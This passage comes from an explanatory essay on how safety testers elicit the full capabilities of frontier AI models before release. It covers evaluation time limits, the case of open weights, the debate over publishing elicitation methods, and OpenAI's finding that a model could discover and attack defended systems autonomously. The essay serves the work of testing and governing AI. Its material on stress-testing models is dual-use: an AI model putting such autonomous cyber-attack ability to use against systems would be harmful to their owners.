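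The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what relevant misusers could do. It gives prompt engineering and fine-tuning as examples but does not single out chains of thought. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI.

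### How hard testers have to search

Testers cannot try every prompt, and a small team usually has days or weeks with a model before release, while its users may have years. In 2024, METR had so little time with an early version of OpenAI's o1 that it could not confidently estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities. A little work on the scaffold had already raised the scores considerably, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

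Under the policies, testers only have to search as hard as the people they are worried about. AISI tries to make this concrete by relating each elicitation method to the technical skill, expert knowledge and computing power that different malicious actors would need to use it. Redwood Research describes the developer's own team as a substitute for an untrusted user, which has to be at least as capable as that user. Testers can make up for having less time by using advantages that most users lack, such as a model that doesn't refuse or permission to fine-tune it.

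That answer is convincing for a single misuser working alone, but misusers can also copy what others publish. Researchers had to discover and measure the effect of "Let's think step by step", but from May 2022 anyone could use it without skill or expense. The relevant effort is therefore the combined effort of everyone who studies the model and shares the results, and Redwood Research concedes that no developer can substitute for the whole research community. A company that runs the model on its own computers can at least test it again when a new technique appears, and add safeguards or withdraw the model. A company that releases the parameters can't take them back, so it needs a much larger safety margin from the start.

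Publishing elicitation results also has a drawback. In the LessWrong discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a critic of METR argues that testers either miss important abilities and create "unwarranted confidence", or find them and show everyone how to get more out of the models. The risk of missing abilities is a good reason to report how hard the testers searched along with every low score. The concern about spreading methods is less persuasive when developers are doing far more of the same work themselves, as another commenter says OpenAI is compared with METR. Testers can also publish a score without the method that produced it.

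A company that adds safeguards as soon as it can't rule out an ability doesn't have to prove that the model lacks it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the critical threshold. OpenAI judged that Astra, "with the right tools and access", could discover new weaknesses in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out attacks on them without a human directing each step.
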